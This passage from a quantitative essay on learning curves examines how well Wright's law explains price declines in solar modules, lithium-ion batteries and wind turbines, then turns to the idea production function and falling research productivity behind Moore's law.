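The table compares the actual price decline in each period with the decline we would expect if the learning rate had always been 26%, an exponent of 0.434. All yearly rates are logarithmic.

| Period | Growth of experience | Actual price decline | Decline at a constant 26% learning rate | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1988 | 0.406 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 27% |
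| 1988–2004 | 0.192 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 18% |
| 2004–2008 | 0.394 | −0.003 | 0.171 | About zero |
| 2008–2013 | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.194 | 42% |
| 2013–2021 | 0.229 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 2021–2025 | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.130 | 52% |

The last row is the least reliable because it joins Gapminder's European price for 2021 to VDMA's year-end price for 2025, converted to 2021 dollars with about 19% inflation.

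The price trend first bent in the late 1980s, when the yearly decline slowed by 0.127. Experience growth slowed by 0.213 at the same time. Multiplying 0.213 by 0.434 gives 0.093, so slower experience growth explains nearly three-quarters of the bend.

From 2004 to 2008, experience grew twice as fast as before, but the shortage kept the price from falling. The price dropped once the shortage ended, giving a learning rate of 42% over the next five years. Because the shortage distorted prices in both periods, neither is a good test of Wright's law on its own. Over the full nine years from 2004 to 2013, the learning rate was 27%, almost exactly the long-run figure.

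Combining the nine years also makes the bend easier to explain. The yearly price decline rose from 0.055 in 1988–2004 to 0.191 in the combined period, an increase of 0.137. Experience growth rose from 0.192 to 0.422. At a constant learning rate, this faster growth accounts for 0.100 of the increase, again nearly three-quarters. With the lower exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar modules, faster experience growth would account for a little under two-thirds of either bend.

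This period also provides some evidence against reverse causality. Installations grew rapidly between 2004 and 2007 while modules were becoming more expensive, so falling prices cannot have caused that growth. Subsidies are a much better explanation. However, this does not show that extra production caused all of the later price decline, and falling prices probably increased sales after 2008.

After 2013, experience growth slowed to 0.229. At a constant learning rate, the yearly price decline should have slowed by 0.084, but it slowed by only 0.065. The price therefore fell somewhat faster than expected from experience growth alone.

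At the bend after 2021, by contrast, the yearly decline sped up by 0.19, and faster experience growth explains only 0.03 of that. In 2023, cumulative shipments grew by about 40%, which should have cut the price by 13 or 14%, but the price fell by half. pv magazine reports that the lower prices fuelled that year's growth in shipments, so causation probably ran in both directions.

### Why the measured learning rate rose to 41%

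VDMA calculates a learning rate of 26.0% for 1976–2025, but 40.8% for 2006–2025. The corresponding exponents are about 0.43 and 0.76. Three more doublings would cut the price by 59% at the lower rate and 79% at the higher rate.

According to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, the higher learning rate reflects rapid growth in manufacturing and continued improvements in technology. Better technology could raise the learning rate, but rapid growth by itself would only make cumulative production double sooner.

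The choice of years matters a great deal here. VDMA chose 2006 because it was the start of Chinese mass production, but silicon was still scarce then. Installed capacity had almost exactly doubled since 2004, so at a 26% learning rate the price should have fallen from $4.11 to $3.04. Instead it rose to $4.52, 49% above the predicted price. The record ends during a glut, when factories were running at less than half capacity.

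We can test how much this matters by moving the endpoints. The table gives the learning rate from a line between the first and last year, using Gapminder's prices and VDMA's price for 2025.

| First year | Last year 2021 | Last year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, before the worst of the shortage | 29% | 33% |
| 2006, during the shortage | 33% | 37% |

The 37% in the bottom right corner is below VDMA's 40.8% for the same years, mainly because VDMA uses its own year-end prices and fits a line through every year rather than only the first and last. Starting in 2004 and ending in 2021 lowers the rate to 29%. The exponent falls from 0.67 to 0.49, which removes more than three-quarters of the excess over the long-run 0.43.

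That probably overstates the effect of the endpoints. Ending in 2021 leaves out both the glut and any real reduction in manufacturing costs since then. Nobody can tell from prices alone how much of the last four years' decline will last once manufacturers need to make a profit again. If a sustainable price at the end of 2025 would have been $0.13 instead of $0.09, for example, the learning rate since 2004 would be about 31% instead of 33%.

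The 26% for the whole record includes the later years, so it is not a clean benchmark either. From 1976 to 2004, the learning rate was 23%. The rise to 29% in 2004–2021 could reflect better returns, but it could also be chance. The exponents for the two periods differ by 0.10. If prices had independent yearly shocks of 0.145, the size Lafond and colleagues estimated, that difference would have a typical error of about 0.14.

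Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, has also improved quite steadily. VDMA calculates that efficiency gains alone have cut the price per watt by about 8% with each doubling since 2010, and notes that this rate has been stable since it began the calculation nine editions ago. The steep price decline must therefore have come mostly from modules becoming cheaper, through lower costs or thinner margins, rather than more powerful.

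VDMA also estimates this other part, at 10.5% per doubling. Together, the two rates amount to a price cut of only about 18% per doubling, so they cannot fully account for a learning rate of 40.8%.

### What made modules cheaper

Cost data would settle much of this, because they exclude margins. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that a typical silicon module cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Compared with installed capacity, these costs give a learning rate of 23% between 1980 and 2001 and 19% between 2001 and 2012. There is no sign of higher returns to experience after 2001. Costs fell at a faster annual rate in the second period only because experience grew faster, at 0.39 a year instead of 0.25.

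Prices fell further than costs over the same period. In 2015 dollars, Gapminder's price was about $4.80 in 2001, well above the cost, and about $0.84 in 2012, well below it. The fall in price relative to cost accounts for about a quarter of the price decline. This estimate is rough because the prices and costs come from different samples of companies, and Kavlak and colleagues warn that their cost data are incomplete. But it suggests that shrinking margins were already making the learning rate look higher by 2012.

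To find out why costs fell, Kavlak and colleagues started with a simplified account of what goes into a module:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power output × yield)

Plant costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Yield is the share of products without faults. In the model, plant costs per module fall by about 17% when a factory's output doubles. Kavlak and colleagues derived this economy of scale from a 1997 study of two plant sizes.

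Several of these variables improved at once, and their effects multiply, so it isn't obvious how much each contributed to the fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues took the logarithmic change in each variable and multiplied it by an average of the costs it affects. Efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, a logarithmic change of 0.49. It affects every part of the cost, because a more efficient module spreads the same expenses over more watts. The average cost over the period, by their method, was about $12.30. Multiplying this by 0.49 gives $6, or 24% of the total fall of $25.

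| Cause | Share of cost decline, 1980–2001 | Share of cost decline, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

Before 2001, many factors contributed to the fall in module costs. Engineers made wafers thinner, from about 500 micrometres to 300, and wasted less silicon when cutting them. Polysilicon fell from $126 a kilogram to $36, partly because the chip industry had learned to produce it more cheaply. After 2001, the price of silicon contributed little to the overall change in cost. It was $26 a kilogram in 2012, so comparing only 2001 and 2012 leaves out the effect of the shortage between them.

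Larger plants were the biggest cause of falling module costs after 2001. A typical plant could make about 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. The world installed only about 270 megawatts in 2001, so a plant of the later size could not have sold most of its modules then. Making larger plants viable was one way market growth lowered costs without workers necessarily learning anything.

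Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the causes by the kind of activity behind them. They attributed 59% of the decline from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, which they define as gradual improvement from routine manufacturing. They credited research with the changes in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use, and learning by doing with the change in yield. These assignments are judgements, and learning by doing deserves more credit if, for instance, routine factory work also helped to reduce silicon use. But research remained the most important cause over the whole period in the alternatives they tried.

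Growing demand still mattered, because subsidies gave companies a reason to build larger plants and do more research. Public and private research spending were similar, so Kavlak and colleagues assumed that private companies produced half of the improvement from research. On that assumption, policies that expanded the market account for about 60% of the cost decline. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would still be about a third.

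The other 40% came from public research and from sources such as the chip industry, and might have happened even with a smaller solar market. It resembles the exogenous trend in wartime production, which accounted for a somewhat larger share. If only 60% of the long-run decline responded to experience, faster production growth explains a little under half of the bend after 2004, rather than the nearly three-quarters calculated earlier. Shrinking margins could explain a good part of the rest.

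### How past forecasts turned out

Most forecasters expected solar modules to stay expensive for much longer than they did. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* reports that, six or seven years earlier, researchers using learning curves and expert surveys had considered $1 per watt realistic by 2030. Swanson was an exception, predicting in 2006 that the price would be below $1 by 2012. The 2012 price in Gapminder's data was $0.95, although the comparison is approximate because of inflation.

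If forecasters had known how much solar capacity the world would install, even a modest learning rate would have led them to predict a price of $1 well before 2030. At a 20% learning rate, the price falls from $4.11 in 2004 to $1 once installed capacity reaches about 245 gigawatts, which happened in 2016. Starting from the inflated 2006 price, it falls to $1 at about 660 gigawatts, reached in 2020. Forecasters who expected the $1 price in 2030 must therefore have assumed much slower growth in production or a much lower learning rate.

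Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity for homes rather than the price of modules. They expected about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The forecast is hard to compare directly with actual costs, which vary with sunshine, labour and interest rates. According to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, electricity from new large solar plants averaged 4.3 cents worldwide in 2024. Small rooftop systems usually cost considerably more per watt to install, so the central forecast was probably too low for most homes in 2020. Homes in sunny countries with cheap installation may have been within the range.

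Lafond and colleagues' 2017 module forecast is easier to check. They assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at 0.318 a year, so their central forecast has the price falling at 0.121 a year. Applying that rate to Gapminder's 2016 price of $0.58 gives the following results in 2021 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.32 | $0.27 |
| 2025 | $0.20 | $0.08 |

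The forecast was fairly accurate for five years and then much too high. The actual 2025 price was still within the 95% range given by the forecast's error formula, but near its lower limit of about $0.065.

An error in the other direction also brought the forecast closer to the actual price. Experience grew by only about 0.25 a year between 2016 and 2025, more slowly than Lafond and colleagues had assumed. With the correct production figures, their central forecast for 2025 would have been about $0.25, further from the actual price. They had made the production assumption mainly to compare Wright's law with a time trend, so the fact that it was wrong doesn't count against their method. But a forecast can look better than the theory behind it when two errors partly cancel, as they did here.

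It is too early to judge the forecasts that Way and colleagues published in 2022. The Oxford Smith School's *Impact on solar energy costs of tripling renewables capacity by 2030* (2023), which draws on their work, forecasts that the cost of solar energy will fall by roughly 40 to 50% by 2030. Module prices fell by that much in 2023 alone, but the cost of solar energy also depends on land, installation, electrical equipment and financing, which have not fallen in cost as fast.

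Other forecasters missed the collapse in module prices too. pv magazine reports on a comparison of 40 studies with 150 scenarios for renewable energy and batteries. The projections in a few studies tracked the decline in the price of large solar systems from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge after polysilicon prices collapsed. A forecaster would have needed to predict how many factories companies would build, and neither a time trend nor an experience curve contains that information.

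Production growth has almost stopped. Manufacturers shipped 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025. Cumulative shipments still grew by 29% in 2025, to 3,178 gigawatts, because their growth rate takes years to adjust to slower production growth. If shipments stay at 706 gigawatts a year, the cumulative total will take four and a half years to double and another nine to double again. Even if the learning rate stayed at 26%, the yearly price decline would then slow from about 8% in 2026 to less than 5% by 2030.

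The price of silver may slow it further. PV Tech reports that silver reached a record $3,729 per kilogram in January 2026 and was still at $2,452 in June. At the June price, the silver in a typical cell costs about 2.5 cents per watt, more than a quarter of the price of a whole module at the end of 2025. Manufacturers expect to cut the silver in the most common type of cell by more than a third by 2036, and some are replacing it with copper.

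## Batteries and wind turbines

Lithium-ion batteries, like solar modules, have become much cheaper. The average battery pack cost 93% less in 2025 than in 2010, although its price rose slightly in 2026. Wind turbine costs have fallen much more slowly. In the data Lafond and colleagues used, experience grew slightly faster for wind than for solar, but turbine costs fell less than a third as fast as module prices. Faster production therefore lowers the cost of solar modules much more than that of wind turbines, although the size of the difference depends partly on what we count.

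### Lithium-ion cells before the electric car

Companies have sold lithium-ion cells since 1991, at first mainly for portable electronics. Researchers who fitted experience curves to cell prices estimated learning rates from 14% to 30%. The projected date for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity ranged from 2009 to 2027, depending on the price series used.

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, investigated why the estimates differed so much. They collected 25 series of cell prices and 27 of market size, and traced them to their original sources where they could. Some researchers had studied different years or had not corrected for inflation. Others had compared the price of cylindrical cells, the oldest and on average the cheapest shape, with sales of cells of every shape.

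Ziegler and Trancik then combined the most reliable series. They found that cell prices had fallen by about 97% since 1991, with brief interruptions around 1995 and 2008. Prices fell by an average of 13.1% a year between 1992 and 2016, or 20.4% for each doubling of the total number of cells sold. They also calculated a learning rate for every stretch of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016. The rates varied widely among the short stretches but showed no clear trend over time, so returns to experience do not seem to have changed much up to 2016.

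The 20.4% learning rate depends on measuring experience in cells. Ziegler and Trancik also tried several other measures. The table gives the learning rate for each and adds the growth of experience it implies under Sahal's identity.

| Price | Measure of experience | Learning rate | Exponent | Implied growth of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | Number of cells | 20.4% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
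| All cells | Storage capacity of those cells | 18.9% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| All cells | Patent filings | 40.1% | 0.74 | 0.19 |

All four rows describe nearly the same yearly price decline. Patents accumulated slowly, so each doubling of patents goes with a large price cut. Storage capacity grew faster than the number of cells because cells came to hold more energy, so each doubling of capacity goes with a smaller price cut than each doubling of cells. Ziegler and Trancik prefer to count cells, since the energy in each cell is partly a result of technical progress rather than a cause of it.

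Cylindrical cells have a higher learning rate, 24%, than cells of all shapes combined. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that learning by doing may be more pronounced within a single design. But cylindrical cells got cheaper at almost the same yearly rate as all cells, and their learning rate is higher because their sales grew more slowly. If manufacturers also learned from making other shapes, 24% is too high.

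### When a better battery is also a smaller one

Price per kilowatt-hour ignores the size of the battery, which matters in a phone or a car. The best cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018. To include this improvement, Ziegler and Trancik divided the price per kilowatt-hour by energy density. By this measure, a cell that costs 20% less per kilowatt-hour and stores 10% more energy per litre is about 27% cheaper, because 0.80/1.10 is about 0.73.

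On this measure, the learning rate rises from 20.4% to 26.6%, and the yearly decline from 13.1% to 17.1%. The two learning rates correspond to exponents of 0.33 and 0.45. The difference of 0.12 is the contribution of energy density, equivalent to a gain of about 8% with each doubling of cells sold.

The combined measure gives a 10% gain in energy density the same weight as a 10% gain in capacity per dollar. Ziegler and Trancik acknowledge that this weighting is an assumption. It may suit a phone, but the owner of a battery at a solar farm has little reason to pay for compactness. Ziegler and Trancik also took energy density from the top 2% of cells each year and prices from the average cell, so the combined measure may not match any cell that people bought.

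For grid storage, price per kilowatt-hour is closer to what the buyer cares about, though how many times a battery can be recharged also matters. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that batteries designed for storage could get cheaper faster than past cells did, because they would not also have to be small and light.

### From laptops to cars

Japanese government statistics have separated car batteries from other lithium-ion batteries since 2012. The price of cells for cars fell much faster than most other cell prices between 2012 and 2015, then declined more gradually. This looks more like a new product catching up than a lasting bend in the whole industry's price trend.

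A longer record comes from BloombergNEF (BNEF), a research company that surveys battery prices every year. Its average covers complete packs, which contain many cells plus electronics and a casing. McKerracher, BNEF's head of clean transport, reports that this average fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is a logarithmic rate of decline of 0.174 a year, compared with 0.140 for cells between 1992 and 2016. The periods overlap and the products differ, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than 0.034.

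Whether vehicles sped up the decline by adding experience depends on how much cumulative output grew. The table shows the learning rate that pack prices would imply for various increases in cumulative output, in kilowatt-hours, between 2010 and 2025.

| Increase in cumulative output | Yearly growth of experience | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 0.26 | 37% |
| 100-fold | 0.31 | 33% |
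| 500-fold | 0.41 | 25% |
| 5,700-fold | 0.58 | 19% |

At the old learning rate of 18.9%, cumulative output would have had to grow 5,700-fold. This is very unlikely for an industry that had already supplied phones and laptops for almost two decades. Cumulative output would also have had to grow faster after 2010 than the 0.46 a year that Ziegler and Trancik's estimates imply for 1992–2016, a period that includes the first years of very rapid growth. In their data, yearly sales grew fastest before 1997.

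A boom in one use takes a long time to speed up a whole industry. Suppose vehicles use 1% of all batteries, and their demand grows by 60% a year while all other demand grows by 10%. Total output grows by only 10.5% in the first year. Vehicle demand takes about 12 years to match all other demand combined, and total output is then growing by 35% a year. Growth in experience, measured by cumulative output, takes even longer to speed up.

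Faster growth in total experience therefore probably explains little of the difference between the two declines. A better explanation is that large packs were a relatively new product in 2010, so experience with packs grew much faster than experience with cells. Cheaper battery chemistry and thinner margins also contributed, at least in recent years.

### The price rises of 2022 and 2026

Pack prices have risen only twice since BNEF's record began. They first rose in 2022, when battery metals became much more expensive. According to Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*, even relatively cheap lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells cost 27% more than in 2021. They were still about 20% cheaper than cells containing nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC), so the growing use of LFP limited the rise in the average price.

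Material prices have a larger effect on the price of a battery as the rest of it gets cheaper. For example, if a pack costs $200 and contains $40 of metals, a 50% rise in metal prices makes it 10% more expensive. Once better manufacturing has cut the pack's price to $110, with the same metals in it, the same rise makes it 18% more expensive. A long decline in manufacturing costs can leave a technology more exposed to material price shocks, even if each doubling of output still cuts manufacturing costs by the same percentage.

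BloombergNEF expected battery packs to cost $152 per kilowatt-hour in 2023, but the actual average was $139. It then fell to $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Metal prices were rising again by 2025, but pack prices still fell that year. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the decline to excess factory capacity, intense competition and the continuing switch to LFP.

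The effect was strongest in batteries for stationary storage, such as those that balance the electricity grid. ESS News' *BNEF* reports that the price of their packs fell 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. Révolution Énergétique's *Les batteries au lithium n'ont jamais été aussi peu chères* says that Chinese factories could make 557 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries a year, nearly double world demand, and describes a price war like the one in solar modules. At a learning rate of 20%, a 45% price drop takes about 2.7 doublings of experience, so most of that year's decline almost certainly came from something other than learning.

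The switch from NMC to LFP also lowers the average price without making any individual battery cheaper. In 2025 an average LFP pack cost $81 and an average NMC pack cost $128. If 10% of buyers switch, the average price falls by $4.70, which is more than half of the decline between 2024 and 2025. This may still be a saving for buyers who don't mind a heavier battery, but for those who need high energy density it is partly a change in the product.

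BNEF then forecast a price of $105 for 2026, but the survey it published in December 2026 found an average of $117. *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026) reports that this price includes transport and tariffs. The table gives some of the survey's figures, as reported in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

| Type of pack | Price per kWh, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
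|---|---|---|
| All packs | $117 | +5% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |

The new survey puts the 2025 price at $111, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Measured from the $108 in earlier headlines, the increase to $117 would be 8% instead of 5%. The $3 difference is about what an inflation adjustment would produce. A price series built from old headlines will therefore understate past declines and overstate the latest rise.

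Production was growing quickly while prices rose. *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports BNEF's forecast for that year's storage installations. Higher-than-expected demand for storage in China led to a shortage of LFP cells just as materials became more expensive. China also reduced its tax rebates for battery exports and introduced a consumption tax, while the United States imposed tariffs. None of this suggests that manufacturers had stopped learning.

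Over the glut and the shortage together, the real price of storage packs still fell by about 32% between 2024 and 2026. Prices peaked early in 2026 and were falling again by December, according to Evelina Stoikou, who runs BNEF's research on battery supply chains. She told Kothari that she expects more gradual declines from now on, because steep drops are typical of young industries. Wright's law also predicts slower declines once an industry's growth slows, even if the learning rate stays constant.

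### Cells, packs and whole systems

In 2026 the cells in an average electric car cost $78 per kilowatt-hour and the whole pack cost $104, so the parts other than the cells made up a quarter of the price. In LFP packs, the cells cost $58 and the whole pack cost $88, so the other parts made up a third. If cells have a learning rate of 20% and the other parts 10%, the learning rate is about 18% for the average car pack and about 17% for the LFP pack.

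The gap is wider for complete storage systems. Joule Post puts the price of Tesla's Megapack 3, a container-sized battery for the grid, at about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation. That is more than three times the average price of a storage pack, because the Megapack also includes an inverter, cooling, controls and software. If storage packs halved in price and nothing else changed, a system priced at $278 per kilowatt-hour would cost only about 16% less.

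One can also measure the cost of the service a battery provides using the levelised cost of electricity, which is a project's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it delivers. For a typical four-hour battery project, it fell 27% in 2025, to $78 per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026). The price of storage packs fell much more that year, by 45%.

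### More turbines, but not much cheaper

Lafond and colleagues have 19 years of data on wind turbines, from a database compiled mostly from studies published before 2010. Cumulative production grew at 0.357 a year and costs fell at 0.038 a year. Over the whole record, cumulative production grew about 600-fold, or more than nine doublings, while costs only halved. With the exponent of 0.38 that they estimated for solar modules, the same growth would have cut costs by 91%.

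Their fitted exponent of 0.071 corresponds to a learning rate of about 5%, while the ratio of the two average rates, 0.106, gives about 7%. Growth in experience did not help explain yearly cost changes. The typical unexplained change was 0.050 for Wright's law and 0.047 for a simple time trend.

Wind's learning rate is so low that a production boom barely bends the cost trend. If the growth of wind experience had doubled to 0.714 a year, the yearly cost decline would have increased by only 0.038, even at the higher exponent of 0.106. With independent yearly shocks of 0.050, an analyst would need about 14 years of data on each side of the bend before the change was twice its typical error. By then, cumulative production would have grown another 22,000-fold, so no industry could sustain the boom long enough to make the bend clear.

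Wind power may still have benefited substantially from growth. Turbines changed a great deal as manufacturers made them bigger, and a measure that leaves out a turbine's output would miss much of the benefit.

### Cost per kilowatt or per kilowatt-hour

Ziegler and Trancik note that learning rates for power technologies commonly use cost per unit of capacity, such as cost per kilowatt. A turbine's capacity is the most power it can generate at any moment. The electricity it generates in a year also depends on the wind and on how much of it the blades catch. Blades that are 10% longer sweep an area 21% larger, and a taller tower usually reaches stronger winds.

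Bigger blades can make an improved turbine more expensive per kilowatt of capacity. Suppose a new model costs 15% more per kilowatt but generates 30% more electricity per kilowatt. If other costs per kilowatt also rise by 15%, each unit of electricity costs about 12% less. On a plot of price per kilowatt, however, the new turbine looks worse than the old one.

More generally, the levelised cost of electricity from a wind farm is

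L = (F·I + M)/H

where I is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, F is the fraction of it that the owner must recover each year, M is the yearly cost of running it, and H is the number of kilowatt-hours it generates in a year. If F stays the same and M changes in proportion to I, L falls at the rate at which I falls plus the rate at which H rises.

The table applies this to three hypothetical turbine industries in which experience grows at 0.357 a year. In the first two, cost per kilowatt follows the same trend as in Lafond and colleagues' turbine data.

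| Yearly change in cost per kW | Yearly change in output per kW | Learning rate per kW | Learning rate per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.038 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| −0.038 | +0.02 | 7% | 11% |
| +0.01 | +0.03 | −2% | 4% |

In the last case, the cost per kilowatt rises by 2% per doubling, while the cost per unit of electricity falls by 4%. A change in design priorities could therefore bend the trend in cost per kilowatt upward while electricity keeps getting cheaper.

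The learning rate also depends on the unit of experience, as it did for batteries. If total capacity grows at 0.357 a year and the average turbine's capacity grows at 0.08, the number of turbines grows at 0.277. The same cost decline then gives a learning rate of 9% per doubling of turbines instead of 7% per doubling of capacity. Counting turbines makes sense if manufacturers learn from each machine they build, while counting capacity gives large machines more weight.

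However, the levelised cost also depends on factors that have little to do with turbine technology. If developers have already used the windiest sites, H falls and electricity becomes more expensive even with identical turbines. Interest rates matter because most of the money is spent on construction. An owner repaying a loan over 25 years pays about 6.4% of the amount borrowed each year at 4% interest and 8.6% at 7%. The higher rate therefore raises the construction part of the cost by about a third.

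### Wind costs since 2020

In 2025, electricity from a new wind farm cost about $40 per megawatt-hour on land and $100 at sea, according to pv magazine. Costs rose slightly that year. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) attributes the rise to supply chain constraints, poorer wind and sun, and market reforms in China.

Costs rose more for offshore wind. Rzeczpospolita's *Przełom cenowy na rynku baterii. Co tanieje, a co drożeje?*, reporting on the same BNEF research, says that strained supply chains raised costs in almost every major market, by 12% worldwide in 2025. In the United Kingdom, newly financed offshore projects cost 69% more than five years earlier, and BNEF expects costs there to remain high until at least 2030.

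A technology with a low learning rate needs a lot of growth to offset such increases. The table shows how many doublings of experience would offset several recent rises. It uses the cell learning rate of 20.4% for batteries and the higher turbine rate of 7.1% for wind.

| Recent rise | Size | Doublings needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| All battery packs, 2026 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Storage packs, 2026 | 23% | 0.9 |
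| Offshore wind worldwide, 2025 | 12% | 1.5 |
| UK offshore wind, five years | 69% | 7.1 |

The wind figures are only a rough guide, because offshore farms also need foundations, cables and ships, whose learning rates may differ from those of turbines. Even so, seven doublings would mean producing more than a hundred times the existing total. A shock that the battery industry could offset with a year or two of growth might exceed the savings from decades of experience in wind.

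BNEF nevertheless expects innovation and competition to make onshore wind power 23% cheaper and offshore wind power 20% cheaper by 2035. At the turbine learning rate of 7.1%, a 23% reduction would require cumulative production to grow almost twelvefold. Unless deployment becomes far faster, most of the expected saving would have to come from turbines that generate more electricity per kilowatt of capacity, cheaper materials and finance, or lower profit margins.

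## Research effort as the input

Production is only one possible driver of improvement. Kavlak and colleagues credited research and development with 59% of the fall in solar module costs, and some fields, such as software, have hardly any production to count. In the standard equation economists use to relate progress to research effort, a change in the growth of effort bends a trend much as a change in production growth does. The equation also shows how a trend can stay straight while each researcher contributes less and less, which seems to have happened with computer chips.

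### The idea production function

The equation is called the idea production function. The American economist Charles Jones introduced this version in 1995:

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort. From here on, g is the yearly growth rate of A, not of production. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how strongly extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1, a technology that is 32 times as advanced needs twice the effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

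If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth forever, and doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. The economist Paul Romer's well-known 1990 model had this property. Jones rejected the model because research effort had risen dramatically while productivity kept growing at a roughly constant rate, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Romer later agreed that something must offset the growth in the number of researchers.

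To find the long-run growth rate, take logarithms of the equation and differentiate with respect to time:

(1/g)·dg/dt = λ·g_S − β·g

where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. In a steady state g doesn't change, so the left side is zero and

g = (λ/β)·g_S

This has the same form as m = b·r, the equation for production. The rate of progress equals input growth multiplied by the returns, which are now λ/β. If effort grows twice as fast, the technology eventually improves twice as fast.

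The two theories are even closer than this suggests. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation for the level of technology:

A^β = A₀^β + β·θ·(the sum of S^λ over time)

When λ is 1, the sum is cumulative research effort. Once the starting term A₀^β becomes relatively small, A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, which is Wright's law with research in place of production.

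### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress with research effort in several fields. Its best-known case is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so g was steady at about 0.35, while the research effort behind it rose about 18-fold, a growth rate of 0.067 a year.

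Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effort, g/S. Because g stayed the same while S rose 18-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years. This decline is not visible on a plot of log density against time, where the line was straight.

Research productivity can fall even when each doubling of effort brings the same return. An 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so about five doublings of density went with each doubling of effort. If that ratio was constant, λ/β was constant too. Wright's law also has a constant return to each doubling, but of units made rather than research effort.

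A trend can also stay straight while λ/β itself falls. If the ratio dropped from 5 to 2.5 while effort growth rose from 0.07 to 0.14 a year, the steady-state growth rate would still be 0.35. Either way, the industry could maintain its pace only by expanding its research, and a forecaster who looked only at the trend would not know this.

According to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers, and 41-fold in the American economy as a whole between the 1930s and the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that extends the finding to other countries.

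### The unit of an idea

One objection is that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, argues that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, one more doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first one did, so the need for more researchers is not surprising.

Guzey and colleagues quantify this objection. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The data fit either a roughly 64,000-fold rise in research productivity, if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, or an 18-fold fall, if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

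In a reply published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit, and that their question was whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This reply is convincing for Moore's law. Guzey and colleagues themselves accept that the unit of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, which is also the question that matters for a bend in a logarithmic trend.

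The medical cases are more vulnerable. Life expectancy tends to rise by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured progress there in years of life saved instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if we measure progress in percentages, but rose 1.2-fold if we assume life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. Bloom and colleagues respond that if even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still. This fairly answers the question in their title, but we can learn little about λ/β from the medical figures, because that ratio assumes steady growth in effort leads to exponential progress.

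### If research effort stopped growing

We can use the idea production function to estimate what would have happened to Moore's law if the industry had stopped expanding its research. With g = 0.35 and effort growing at 0.067 a year, λ/β is 5.2. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

Suppose effort then stays at its current level. With g_S = 0, the equation for the change in g becomes

dg/dt = −β·g²

and its solution is

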